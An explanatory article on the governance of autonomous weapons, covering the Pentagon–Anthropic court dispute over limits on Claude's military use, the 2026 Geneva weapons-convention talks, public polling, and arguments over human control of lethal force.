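The Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic disputed who may set such limits. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military wouldn't use its model, Claude, for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions and designated the company a supply-chain risk. On September 25, 2026, a federal appeals court upheld the designation two to one, and on October 13 Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, as The Next Web reports in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026).

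The appeals court majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. In August, a federal court in California had ruled that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer describes both rulings in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) and reports that the appeals decision still stood in mid-November.

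Neither court had to decide whether autonomous weapons are right. The government can fairly say that elected leaders, not a company's executives, should decide how a country defends itself. The company can reply that a supplier may refuse work it thinks is wrong, and that the government can still go elsewhere. Polls can't resolve this dispute. Three quarters of Americans may support limits on these uses, but that doesn't give a private company authority over the army. The government won an election, but that wasn't a public decision about autonomous weapons. A law from Congress would settle the matter more legitimately than a contract or a poll.

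#### The talks in Geneva

The main international forum is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty with 128 member states. Its members met in Geneva in November to decide whether to begin negotiating binding rules on autonomous weapons. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that they did not agree to do so. Instead, a group of government experts will draft a text in 2027 and 2028, and the members will decide only after that whether it should be binding. Britain, France and Germany had proposed before the meeting to leave that question open.

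Most of the convention's members supported a binding agreement or were open to negotiating one. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 such states at the conference. *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026) quotes the group's director, who put the number of opponents worldwide at only about a dozen. But the convention works by consensus, so a few states can block a decision. States that want a treaty could negotiate one elsewhere, as others did for landmines and cluster bombs. It would bind only the countries that joined, which would probably not include the United States or Russia.

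A government's vote may also differ from its public's view. In the 2018 Ipsos poll, 59% of Russians and 52% of Americans opposed using autonomous weapons in war, though both governments have resisted a treaty. Israel's government opposes one too, and 41% of Israelis opposed using the weapons.

Governments that reject binding rules argue that existing humanitarian law is sufficient. The United States prefers voluntary guidelines, and before the meeting it proposed five years of talks towards a non-binding agreement, according to The Straits Times' *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons* (2026). Russia has argued that the talks must balance humanitarian concerns against countries' defence interests.

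Opponents of a ban on autonomous weapons have a reasonable case where error is concerned. The laws of war already forbid attacks that don't distinguish soldiers from civilians, whatever the weapon, and attacks whose expected harm to civilians is excessive for the military advantage. Using an autonomous weapon that can't meet those rules is already illegal, and banning one that can meet them better than a pilot could lead to more civilian deaths. Opponents might add that a treaty would restrain only the countries that keep their promises.

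The International Committee of the Red Cross replies that existing law doesn't sufficiently address the specific risks of autonomous weapons. One such risk is unpredictability. A commander has to weigh the expected harm to civilians before an attack, and he can't do that if he doesn't know what the weapon will hit. The UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, wants to prohibit systems whose effects humans can't adequately understand, predict or control. In *ICRC president*, a speech to the UN Security Council three days after the Geneva meeting, the Committee's president, Mirjana Spoljaric (2026), argued that no weapon should put the conduct of hostilities beyond human control.

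Existing law also doesn't address the concerns of people who object in principle to letting a machine decide on an attack, because it regulates what the attack does to its victims. Governments may think that objection is mistaken, but they can't answer it by citing rules about civilian deaths.

In an address to AI scientists on October 30, 2026, Pope Leo XIV argued from principle that decisions about life, freedom and the use of force must stay under human oversight, according to Catholic World News in *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI's development* (2026). He warned that giving AI systems legal personhood could obscure human responsibility. He added that many of the ethical principles are already known, but the institutions to put them into practice, especially international ones, are missing.

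Hardly anyone argues against human oversight as such. Even the Pentagon's directive calls for human judgement. The parties disagree about how much oversight is enough, and Tan (2026) points out in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that they also disagree about what "autonomous weapons" means. An officer might activate a drone in the morning, knowing roughly where it will search, and learn in the evening which house it hit. Some governments would call that human control, and the experts in Geneva have two years to decide in writing whether it is.
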